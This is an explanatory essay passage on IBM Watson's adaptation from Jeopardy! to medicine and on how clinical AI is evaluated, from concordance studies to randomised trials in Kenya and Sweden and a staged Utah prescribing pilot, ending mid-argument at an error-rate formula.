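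The team combined the scores with a model trained on old clues with known answers. The model learned how much weight to give each score and produced a confidence for each answer. Answering a clue this way took two hours on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores to answer in three to five seconds.

Confidence mattered because a player loses the value of the clue for a wrong answer but can stay silent when unsure. Watson got about 85% right when it answered only the 70% of clues it was most confident about, and roughly two-thirds right when it answered all of them.

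### Text first, databases second

Watson could look up the answer directly in databases such as DBpedia and YAGO for fewer than 2% of clues. It first had to recognise which relation a clue was about, and the clues covered a huge range of relations in many different wordings. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated from 20,000 clues that even a program good at recognising the most common relations would help with at most about 25% of clues.

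They also compared two simple systems, one that only searched text and one that only looked up related names in a database. The text system got more clues right when it had to answer all of them, but its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were correct. When the database system found a good match, its confidence was a better guide, but it found good matches for far fewer clues.

Watson therefore relied mainly on text to find answers and often used structured data to check them. One clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because the news had often covered its border dispute with Chile. Geographical data helped Watson correctly choose Argentina.

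Even before the medical work, tests suggested that success on one set of questions did not automatically carry over to another. The team tried Watson on factoid questions from TREC, a series of public tests for search and question-answering systems. In 2010 it got 51% right without adaptation and 67% after the team retrained it and added components for TREC. IBM's previous system, which had scored about 33% in TREC tests, got only 13% of Jeopardy! clues right after four weeks of adaptation. Moving to medicine was a much bigger change than moving between TREC and Jeopardy!.

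### Training on Doctor's Dilemma

IBM planned something more ambitious for medicine than a quiz player. *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013) proposes a system that would let doctors explore many possible explanations with the evidence for each, and would identify missing information and ask for it. Lally and colleagues point out that the quiz version had been largely non-interactive.

A set of slides published by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes three kinds of adaptation:

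- New content included the Merck Manual, other medical textbooks, journals, clinical guidelines and a study guide for doctors. The team used the UMLS to label the medical concepts in these texts and their semantic types, so that Watson could also search by concept.
- New training used 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition for trainee doctors run by the American College of Physicians. These helped Watson learn which kinds of evidence to trust in medicine.
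- New functions included specialised programs for analysing medical questions, proposing answers and weighing the evidence.

Doctor's Dilemma questions are much like quiz clues. One question is which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease, and the answer is APC. Another is which syndrome causes joint pain, abdominal pain, a raised purple rash and signs of kidney inflammation, and the answer is Henoch-Schönlein purpura. The second question gives the textbook features of one disease, without a patient's age, other illnesses or irrelevant complaints.

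The team then tested Watson on 188 questions it had not seen. William Hersh, a specialist in medical information systems, reviewed the results in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine*. Watson's top ten answers included the correct one for 49% of questions before adaptation and 77% after. This measure suits a tool that gives doctors a list to consider, but it doesn't show how often Watson's first answer was right. That figure could be much lower than 77%.

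Hersh objected that the study did not compare Watson with any other search tool. When he typed its three sample questions into Google, the top result gave the right answer each time. Three questions are too few to rank the two systems, but they show that such questions can be easy to look up. Hersh also objected that the researchers had published none of the 188 test questions and had not studied whether Watson told doctors anything new or changed their decisions.

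Adapting Watson also required a lot of expert work. In *AdaptWatson*, Ferrucci and Brown (2012) explain that specialists had to review Watson's answers because it sometimes found a correct one that was missing from the answer key. They warn that developing methods that work across a new field is very hard, and perhaps impossible, without enough data for training and testing. IBM had many thousands of old quiz clues with known answers, but patient cases with reliable answers are much harder to collect.

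### WatsonPaths and the case of the trembling hand

IBM's researchers next asked medical experts how they solved scenario questions. Many drew a diagram that led from the patient's findings to possible causes and then to a conclusion. WatsonPaths, which Lally and colleagues built, works in a similar way.

One of their cases is a 63-year-old patient whose left hand began to tremble at rest two years ago. The tremor now affects the whole arm, the patient's face shows little expression, and walking is difficult. The question is which part of the nervous system is most likely affected. The answer is the substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, but one must first recognise that the patient has Parkinson's disease.

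WatsonPaths starts by extracting findings from the text. It looks up terms in a dictionary built from the UMLS Metathesaurus, Wikipedia redirects and lists of medical abbreviations. It uses the UMLS Semantic Network to sort the terms into types. A trained model then marks the findings, along with details such as timing and negation.

Next, WatsonPaths turns the findings into subquestions for Watson, using a small map of medical relations to choose them. For example, the map links findings to diseases, so one subquestion is which disease causes this combination of tremor, blank face and trouble walking. Watson's answers include Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease.

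WatsonPaths also works backwards from each answer option. For the substantia nigra, it generates the question "In what disease is substantia nigra most likely affected?", and one answer is "Parkinson disease". A UMLS-based program identifies this as another name for "Parkinson's disease", which completes a path from the tremor to the substantia nigra.

Finally, the system calculates how strongly the findings support each option. Suppose the tremor indicates Parkinson's disease with a strength of 0.8 and the difficulty walking does so with a strength of 0.4. If they are independent reasons for the diagnosis, its probability is:

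1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88

If the link from Parkinson's disease to the answer has a strength of 0.9, the answer gets 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79.

Lally and colleagues admit that this reasoning can go wrong. Lyme disease can cause fever, but fever is weak evidence for Lyme disease because many other illnesses also cause it. Internist-1 had used separate numbers for these two facts, called frequency and evoking strength. The WatsonPaths team tried a version that reasoned from diseases to their effects, but it did not detectably improve accuracy. The final system combined several methods of calculation, with weights learned from 1,000 practice questions.

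The test used 500 other questions from commercial exam preparation material. Each had about five options, so guessing would have got 19.8% right. The researchers excluded questions that required looking at an image, much as IBM and the quiz's producers had excluded picture and sound clues from the match.

| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
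| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Both gains over Watson were statistically significant. WatsonPaths did better when a second finding ruled out the obvious diagnosis, and irrelevant details affected its answers less. Watson did well mainly on short questions where one phrase pointed strongly to the answer, as in a quiz clue.

WatsonPaths got 30 more questions right than Watson, and 16 of these were diagnosis questions. On the 344 questions that asked for something other than a diagnosis, such as the treatment or the organism responsible, WatsonPaths scored about 41% and Watson about 37%. Most of those questions require a diagnosis and then a further step, so there are more chances to make a mistake.

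Extracting the findings was itself a weak point. On unseen cases, 71% of what the program extracted was correct, and it found 65% of what it should have. If it had an independent 65% chance of finding each one, it would extract all four main findings in the Parkinson's case only about 18% of the time. The program can sometimes reach the right diagnosis with a finding missing, but it may fail if that finding is the one that rules out a likely alternative.

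The WatsonPaths results don't show how much the UMLS contributed, because the researchers did not test a version without it. The UMLS supplied names and types, while most of the medical facts came from answers Watson found in text. WatsonPaths is therefore better evidence for breaking a case into parts than for using a curated medical graph.

### Problem lists from real records

Real patient records were harder to use than exam questions. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*, the Watson engineer Mike Barborak gives the example of a patient who hands over hundreds of pages of records and asks what is wrong. He says this "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer".

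IBM also tried a narrower task, listing a patient's current medical problems. Hospital records usually have a section for this, but it is often unreliable. According to the slides published by NIST, any doctor can add a problem and few delete old ones, so the lists often contradict themselves. The notes are also full of copied text, misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations. When the Watson team examined the records, they were surprised to find that users could not even search a patient's record for a word such as "rash".

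*Automated Problem List Generation from Electronic Medical Records in IBM Watson* (Devarakonda and Tsou, 2015) describes the resulting system. The system first matches terms throughout the record to UMLS concept identifiers, then converts the concepts to a subset of SNOMED CT meant for problem lists. If a concept has no exact match in the subset, the system uses the nearest broader concept in the UMLS hierarchy that does.

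This first step found an average of 135 possible problems per patient. It found more than 90% of the real ones, but fewer than 10% of its suggestions were right. A trained model then cut the list to about nine. The model used how common each problem was, when and where in the record it appeared, and whether the patient was taking a medicine for it. Medicines were among the most useful clues, partly because their names are fairly standard. Laboratory tests did not help. Hospitals often use their own abbreviations for tests, which made the tests harder to match to the UMLS, and interpreting the results takes much more medical knowledge.

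To create an answer key, two medical students listed the problems in 199 records from the Cleveland Clinic, and a physician settled their disagreements. On the 40 records reserved for testing, the system found 70% of the problems, and 67% of the problems it listed were correct. A typical list of nine would have about six correct entries and three wrong ones, and would miss two or three real problems. With a lower threshold for listing a problem, the system found 80% of the problems, but only 53% of its entries were correct.

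Some of the false entries occurred because the system misread negated statements. Some of the missed problems were diseases that no doctor had yet diagnosed, although the recorded symptoms implied them. Finding those diseases would have required making a diagnosis, but the system was built to summarise records.

Devarakonda and Tsou expected the method to work well in other hospitals. Their evidence was limited, because every record came from one hospital system and the model used that system's diagnosis frequencies. Lally and colleagues mention a discouraging precedent, a program from 1972. It diagnosed abdominal pain about as well as experienced doctors at the hospital in Leeds where researchers developed it, but did not adapt successfully to other hospitals.

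### The argument from task differences

The case against expecting a quiz champion to be good at medicine rests on four differences between the tasks:

| | Quiz clue | Patient's case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The clue contains all the player will get | Important facts may be missing until someone asks or runs a test |
| Answers | One accepted answer | Several diagnoses or treatments may be right |
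| Source | Some document usually states the answer | The answer depends on combining general knowledge with facts about the patient |
| Errors | A wrong answer costs money | A wrong answer can injure or kill |

In an early demonstration of Watson, the presenters chose the informative facts about a patient, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask. According to Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011), they gave Watson one fact after another, including blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. Its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence. The home in Connecticut was useful because Lyme disease is common there, but a doctor would have to think of asking where the patient lives.

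The second difference made WatsonPaths harder to train. A subquestion such as "What causes hypertension?" has many correct answers, so the researchers could not easily build an answer key. They instead used Doctor's Dilemma questions, which have a single best answer. On the exam questions, WatsonPaths could also rely on exactly one option being right, whereas a real patient may have two new diseases at once, or none.

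The third difference is that medical cases usually require more steps than quiz clues, and sometimes no document has the answer. All but 5.3% of the quiz answers that Chu-Carroll and Fan checked were titles of Wikipedia articles, though some clues still required combining facts from different places. One asked for an old word for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue, and Watson had to find a word that fitted both descriptions ("rapscallion"). When IBM tried to model the decisions of leading lung cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, some of the answers were not yet in any article or guideline, so the developers had to learn them from how the doctors practised.

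Errors have different consequences in a quiz and in medicine. If we ignore the other players, a quiz contestant gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, because a right answer wins as much as a wrong one loses. Popular Science points out that 80% confidence is enough for Watson to risk money but leaves a one-in-five chance of a wrong diagnosis.

Whether 80% is enough in medicine depends on the treatment. If treating the right disease brings a benefit *B* and treating the wrong one does harm *H*, treatment is worthwhile on average when:

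*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be for a dangerous operation, the doctor needs to be more than 90% confident. If the benefit is nine times the harm, as with a fairly safe drug for an infection that can kill within hours, 10% is enough. Confidence of 80% would therefore be too low for the operation but far more than necessary for the drug. The quiz did not test whether Watson could make this distinction, estimate the benefits and harms for a particular patient, or judge whether a further test would be better than treating immediately, all of which a medical system has to do.

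Doctors may also not use a system that does well on tests, a practical problem that the four differences leave out. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, recommended acceptable antibiotics in 69% of test cases, better than most infectious disease specialists. But according to the slides published by NIST, doctors never used it in practice, largely because they lacked access to it and needed more than 30 minutes to enter each case.

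### Whether Watson was simply too weak

One can object that Watson's poor results in medicine had little to do with how medicine differs from a quiz. WatsonPaths got 48% of its exam questions right, while recent language models score above 95% on MedQA, which also consists mostly of scenario questions. The two question sets differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The improvement must have come from better systems, since patients' cases did not become more like quiz clues in the meantime.

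The objection is right about exam questions. Watson often failed to extract the findings from a case or combine them correctly, and newer models do both far better. Lally and colleagues expected the biggest improvements to come from a better Watson. A language model can also read a doctor's ordinary notes, which removes much of the typing that made MYCIN impractical.

Because of this progress, most of the third premise no longer holds. Exam cases are usually new combinations of findings that no document describes, and the models still choose the right answer. The premise still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down or given to the model. For example, a doctor deciding which kind of pneumonia a patient has will want to know which kinds the local laboratory has confirmed in recent weeks. A model could use that information too, but only if someone connected the model to the hospital's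 records.

The other three premises still hold, because an exam case, like a quiz clue, supplies the facts, has one right answer and carries only a small penalty for mistakes. The penalty is even smaller than on Jeopardy!, since a candidate loses a mark but no money, and guessing is usually better than leaving a blank. A system could therefore get a perfect score without being able to collect the right information, cope with several reasonable answers or weigh the harm of a mistake. The models' accuracy fell when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options, which is some evidence that the single correct option still helps them.

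Exams can also leave out some kinds of reasoning. Lally and colleagues doubted that a system needed to reason about the order of events to do well on the US medical licensing exam. But slides published by NIST list changes in a patient's signs and symptoms over time among the things Watson would have to handle in real records.

Unlike the quiz version of Watson, current models can ask a patient questions, suggest several diagnoses and advise an urgent test. Trials with clinicians and patients are needed to show how well they do so. IBM had not published such evidence for its cancer product, Watson for Oncology, when Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* appeared.

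Watson's history is also weaker evidence against current models than people often assume. Watson did very well on quiz clues but poorly on medical exam questions, so it is not an example of a system that mastered medical exams but failed with patients.

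## Testing clinical AI with clinicians and patients

Researchers have four main ways to test whether clinical AI helps patients, and each brings the test closer to real care.

| Test | What happens | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors | Researchers compare the software's advice on past cases with what doctors chose | The advice resembles current practice |
| Simulated use | People use the software on written cases | Users can get good answers out of it |
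| Supervised use | Clinicians use it at work and check what it produces | It copes with real records, and clinicians catch its mistakes |
| Trial measuring health | Researchers assign care with or without the software at random and follow the patients | Patients do better, or at least no worse |

### How IBM trained Watson for Oncology

Many tests compared the recommendations of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer product, with those of doctors. The product sorted treatments for each patient into three groups, labelled "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In 2012, the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre agreed to train it, and by 2018 IBM counted 230 hospitals as users.

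STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described two internal presentations from 2017 by Andrew Norden, then a senior doctor at IBM Watson Health. According to the presentations, the system had learned from invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors supplied the treatment recommendations for each type of cancer. The advice therefore reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital, and some of it departed from US national guidelines. IBM executives had told customers that the advice was based on data from real patients.

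The presentations mentioned several unsafe recommendations. In one, the software proposed chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Checking the recommendation for contraindications in a drug database could have caught this error.

Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real patient. The documents contain no report of harm to any patient. The reply is only partly reassuring, though, because IBM was already selling the product when Norden gave the example.

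The cancer centre also defended the invented cases, arguing that old records show which treatments doctors used at the time and that standards in cancer care change quickly. That is fair, but an invented patient has no outcome, so nobody can check whether the recommended treatment worked. IBM said it had improved the software through 11 releases in the previous year and had added national guidelines for several cancers.

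### Concordance of 81.52%

Studies of Watson for Oncology usually measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched that of a group of doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and found concordance of 81.52%. Agreement was highest for breast cancer and lowest for stomach cancer.

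In this figure, a match means that the doctors' choice was in either the "recommended" or the "for consideration" group. A program is more likely to match if it puts more treatments in those groups. One that put every standard treatment in one of the two groups could score close to 100% without helping anyone choose.

Concordance also varies widely around the average, depending on the hospital and the cancer. A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of the product, in which concordance ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Concordance was generally lower for advanced cancer, for older patients and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get.

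In one presentation, Norden himself described IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company, because it was already selling the system around the world.

### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) examined patients treated for breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. It compared each patient's treatment with the recommendation from IBM's Watson for Oncology. When the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was which.

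| Result for 313 pairs | Number |
|---|---|
| Identical, so the panel did not review them | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the hospital's preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 |
| Only the hospital's unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The panel found at least one treatment unacceptable in 94 pairs (30%). It found Watson's unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the hospital's in 47 (15%). In one case, the panel rejected Watson's choice of chemotherapy as too toxic for a 75-year-old. In another, the hospital had given a 70-year-old only palliative radiation, and the panel thought the patient should have had chemotherapy.

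Simple concordance would have been 53%, and the other 147 pairs would have counted against Watson. Yet the panel found Watson's choice acceptable in 72 of those 147, and better than the hospital's in 37. Concordance can also overstate performance. For one patient with rectal cancer, the panel rejected both treatments as out of date. If the two treatments had been identical, the pair would have counted as a success without review.

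The study's panel used its own hospital's practice as the standard, which favoured the hospital's doctors. But the researchers included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, which favoured Watson. The panel also judged treatments from 2017 and 2018 by the standards of 2019. IBM paid for the study and employed some of its authors.

### Why agreement is not benefit

Software can improve a doctor's decision only if it gives a different, correct answer and the doctor accepts it. A Dutch company working with IBM to introduce the system told STAT that it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

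It is more useful to measure how often doctors change their decisions and whether the changes are good ones. Suwanvecho and colleagues cite a study in which doctors used Watson for Oncology when discussing difficult breast cancer cases. The doctors changed their decision in 5% of cases, and the share of decisions that followed guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. This is better evidence than concordance, but it doesn't show that patients lived longer.

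Checking whether patients live longer when their treatment matches a model's choice does not solve the problem either. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, asked three language models to choose treatments for 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer. The treatment patients had actually received matched ChatGPT 4o's choice in 31.1% of cases. After adjustment for other differences, a match was associated with a death rate about 26% lower among patients with early cancer but 65% higher among those with advanced cancer.

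Differences in liver function may explain why treatment that matched the model's advice was associated with longer survival in early cancer and shorter survival in advanced cancer. Doctors gave more weight than the models to liver function and less to the tumour. In early disease, doctors avoided surgery and other curative treatments if the liver was weak, so the patients who got the treatment the model advised probably had healthier livers. In advanced disease, doctors often treated the tumour directly if the liver was still working well, although guidelines recommended drugs that act on the whole body. The patients whose treatment differed from the model's advice may therefore have been the healthier ones. Statistical adjustment may not have removed these differences completely, so the results do not show that following the advice itself improved or worsened survival.

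Agreement between software and clinicians also depends on how much people prepare the case information beforehand. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* describes a test in which several models chose between open surgery and valve replacement through a blood vessel for 80 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. The researchers measured agreement with the hospital's heart team on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models scored between −0.47 and 0.22 with the original medical reports, and between −0.02 and 0.63 with case summaries prepared by people, plus guideline text. A hospital that tests software only on prepared summaries could badly overestimate how well the software will perform on the hospital's own records.

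### MD Anderson's $62.1 million project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on a separate Watson project and then abandoned it. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* reports that auditors found the centre had skirted its university system's purchasing rules. Breaking those rules is a fault in how the hospital bought the software and is not evidence of whether its advice was good for patients, though people often cite the project as proof that Watson failed in medicine. Judging the advice would require testing it.

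### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest simulated study in this section is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026. It tested language models with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of a patient and imagined being that person at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache while out with friends. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

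The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
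| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Much of the models' knowledge was therefore lost, partly because participants left out important details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and participants added further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

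The second loss came after the model had suggested a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A medical knowledge graph might help a model decide which symptom to ask about next, but it would do little to help a person choose between two plausible diagnoses.

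Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time on average, and Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people using it. The models' poor judgement was therefore part of the problem, along with poor communication.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

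The participants were not ill, which could affect the results in either direction. A person with a real headache can feel where it hurts and does not have to remember a script, but may also be frightened or in pain.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models know more medicine. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports a clinical reasoning test in which scores rose from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4, but this was again a test of models by themselves. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details and explaining which suggestion matters most, but measuring that would require repeating the experiment with people.

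### Doctors and students with written cases

One might expect doctors to use a model's suggestions better than the public does. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested this in the ALLIANCE trial with Prof. Valmed, a language model system that can be sold for medical use in the European Union. In the trial, described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases. Half the doctors used Prof. Valmed and half used their normal sources.

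According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases when they used the Prof. Valmed software and 35.0% when they used a search engine or textbook instead. Both groups had started at about 22% to 23% before consulting anything, so the software helped, but no more than the other sources did. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed, compared with 206 without it.

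Doctors who used Prof. Valmed were on average 57% confident in their diagnoses, far above their accuracy. The tool saved time, but a doctor who is too confident may not order the test that would reveal a mistake. However, three cases are too few to judge the product in general. Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, which is what it would score if it could solve only one of the three cases.

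An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had a more positive result. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker et al., 2025) found that students diagnosed cases more accurately with a language model than with conventional sources, and more accurately than the model did alone. The students with the model took longer, 505 seconds against 287, perhaps because they checked its suggestions instead of accepting them.

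Across many such studies, the average gain is small. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined 15 studies with 498 doctors and found an improvement in diagnostic accuracy of 0.20 standard deviations. In an updated version with 42 studies, the improvement was 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an average doctor with a model would do better than about 59% of doctors without one. Most of the studies used simulated settings, so the figure may not apply to a busy clinic.

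A correct diagnosis can also cost more than it should. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the ones doctors recommended. Extra tests are worth paying for if they find serious disease early, but they can also lead to false alarms and unnecessary procedures. Comparing costs alone cannot show whether the extra tests were worthwhile.

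High costs are avoidable. A commentary in Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that worked within a budget of $8,000 on 56 difficult cases. It was right about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the accuracy comparison is unfair. The result is better evidence that developers can design a system to limit costs than that the system is more accurate than doctors.

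### Discharge summaries

Writing documents is a more promising use, because a clinician can check a draft before it affects anyone. Discharge summaries, for example, tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital. Hospital doctors often write them in a hurry from notes scattered across several systems.

Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a test on 1,294 past hospital stays. GPT-4o-mini wrote the discharge summaries for half of them, and the other half kept the doctor's original. Twelve doctors rated the summaries without knowing which were written by AI. They would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the originals.

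The AI summaries also seemed less dangerous than the doctors' summaries. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the doctors'. Ordinary summaries by busy doctors are the right comparison because the software would replace them. But more than a quarter of the AI summaries still had this level of potential harm, so a hospital could not safely send them out without checking them first.

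A Dutch hospital had less favourable results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, again without knowing the source. The AI summaries were shorter and about as correct, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the doctor's in 95.5%. The two hospitals' doctors may have differed as much as the software did, so each hospital has good reason to run its own comparison.

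Both of these tests used finished summaries, whereas a pilot at Stanford showed what happens when doctors edit AI drafts during a shift. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 hospital doctors used summaries from a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro for ten weeks. The summaries had low potential for harm, and the doctors saved a little time and reported less burnout. A pilot of this size can reveal common problems but would probably miss a dangerous error that occurs once in several thousand summaries.

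### From supervised use to a trial in Kenya

The most complete series of tests comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. Penda's software, AI Consult, checks the officers' electronic notes in the background. It shows green for no problem found, yellow for a possible concern and red for a likely serious mistake. The version in the later trial used GPT-4o, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

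In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found harmful advice in 7.8% of 1,469 records from supervised use. Clinicians kept 67 pieces of harmful advice in their final notes. Human review therefore reduces the risk from bad advice but does not remove it, and a hospital should measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

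A much larger study later compared visits with and without the software. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covers 39,849 visits and reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult. Several authors were affiliated with Penda. The study did not settle whether patients were healthier with the software, though that would be expected from fewer errors in the records.

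*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it, but after adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The adjustment reversed the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages can be misleading, so the adjusted result is more reliable.

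Even the adjusted result was not statistically significant. It is consistent with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Other results were better. Reviewers read 2,000 of the records and found that clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The software cost four cents per patient, and consultations took no more time. But the reviewers could judge only what was in the notes, so fuller notes, as well as better care, may explain the difference. However, clinicians with AI Consult identified slightly fewer people at risk of type 2 diabetes.

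Better records might not lead to fewer treatment failures for at least two reasons. About 98% of patients did well in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Changing how the software presents its alerts might therefore achieve more than giving it better medical knowledge.

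The trial's summary describes AI Consult as safe, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions or six deaths to the software. But Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that measuring a modest effect on deaths and admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

Trials like this one can be out of date by the time they are published. It ended in 2025 and came out in June 2026, when much stronger models than GPT-4o were available. A stronger model might give wrong advice less often, but it would not necessarily persuade clinicians to follow advice that was already right.

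### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The Swedish mammography trial shows that AI can do well in a large randomised test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. The software reads X-ray images and is not a language model or a knowledge graph, so its success does not carry over directly to those systems.

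| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main measure, in the last row, was the rate of cancers that screening did not find and that came to light before the next round or within two years. This rate is a good test of whether the software misses dangerous disease. It was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it met that standard. The software also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

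The trial measured cancers that appeared later, which is a much closer measure of patients' health than agreement with radiologists, but it did not show that fewer women died. Screening suits this kind of trial because the task is narrow and the right answer usually becomes clear in time. A similar trial of general medical advice would need far more people, because such advice covers thousands of problems and many patients get better whatever the advice.

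### Releasing oversight in stages

A hospital or regulator can introduce software gradually and let it act more freely as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

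A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample. Acne creams are a sensible place to start, since a wrong choice will seldom cause serious harm before someone can correct it.

The number of patients at each stage limits what the reviewers can learn. If they find no harmful errors among *n* patients, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly:

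3 ÷ *n*

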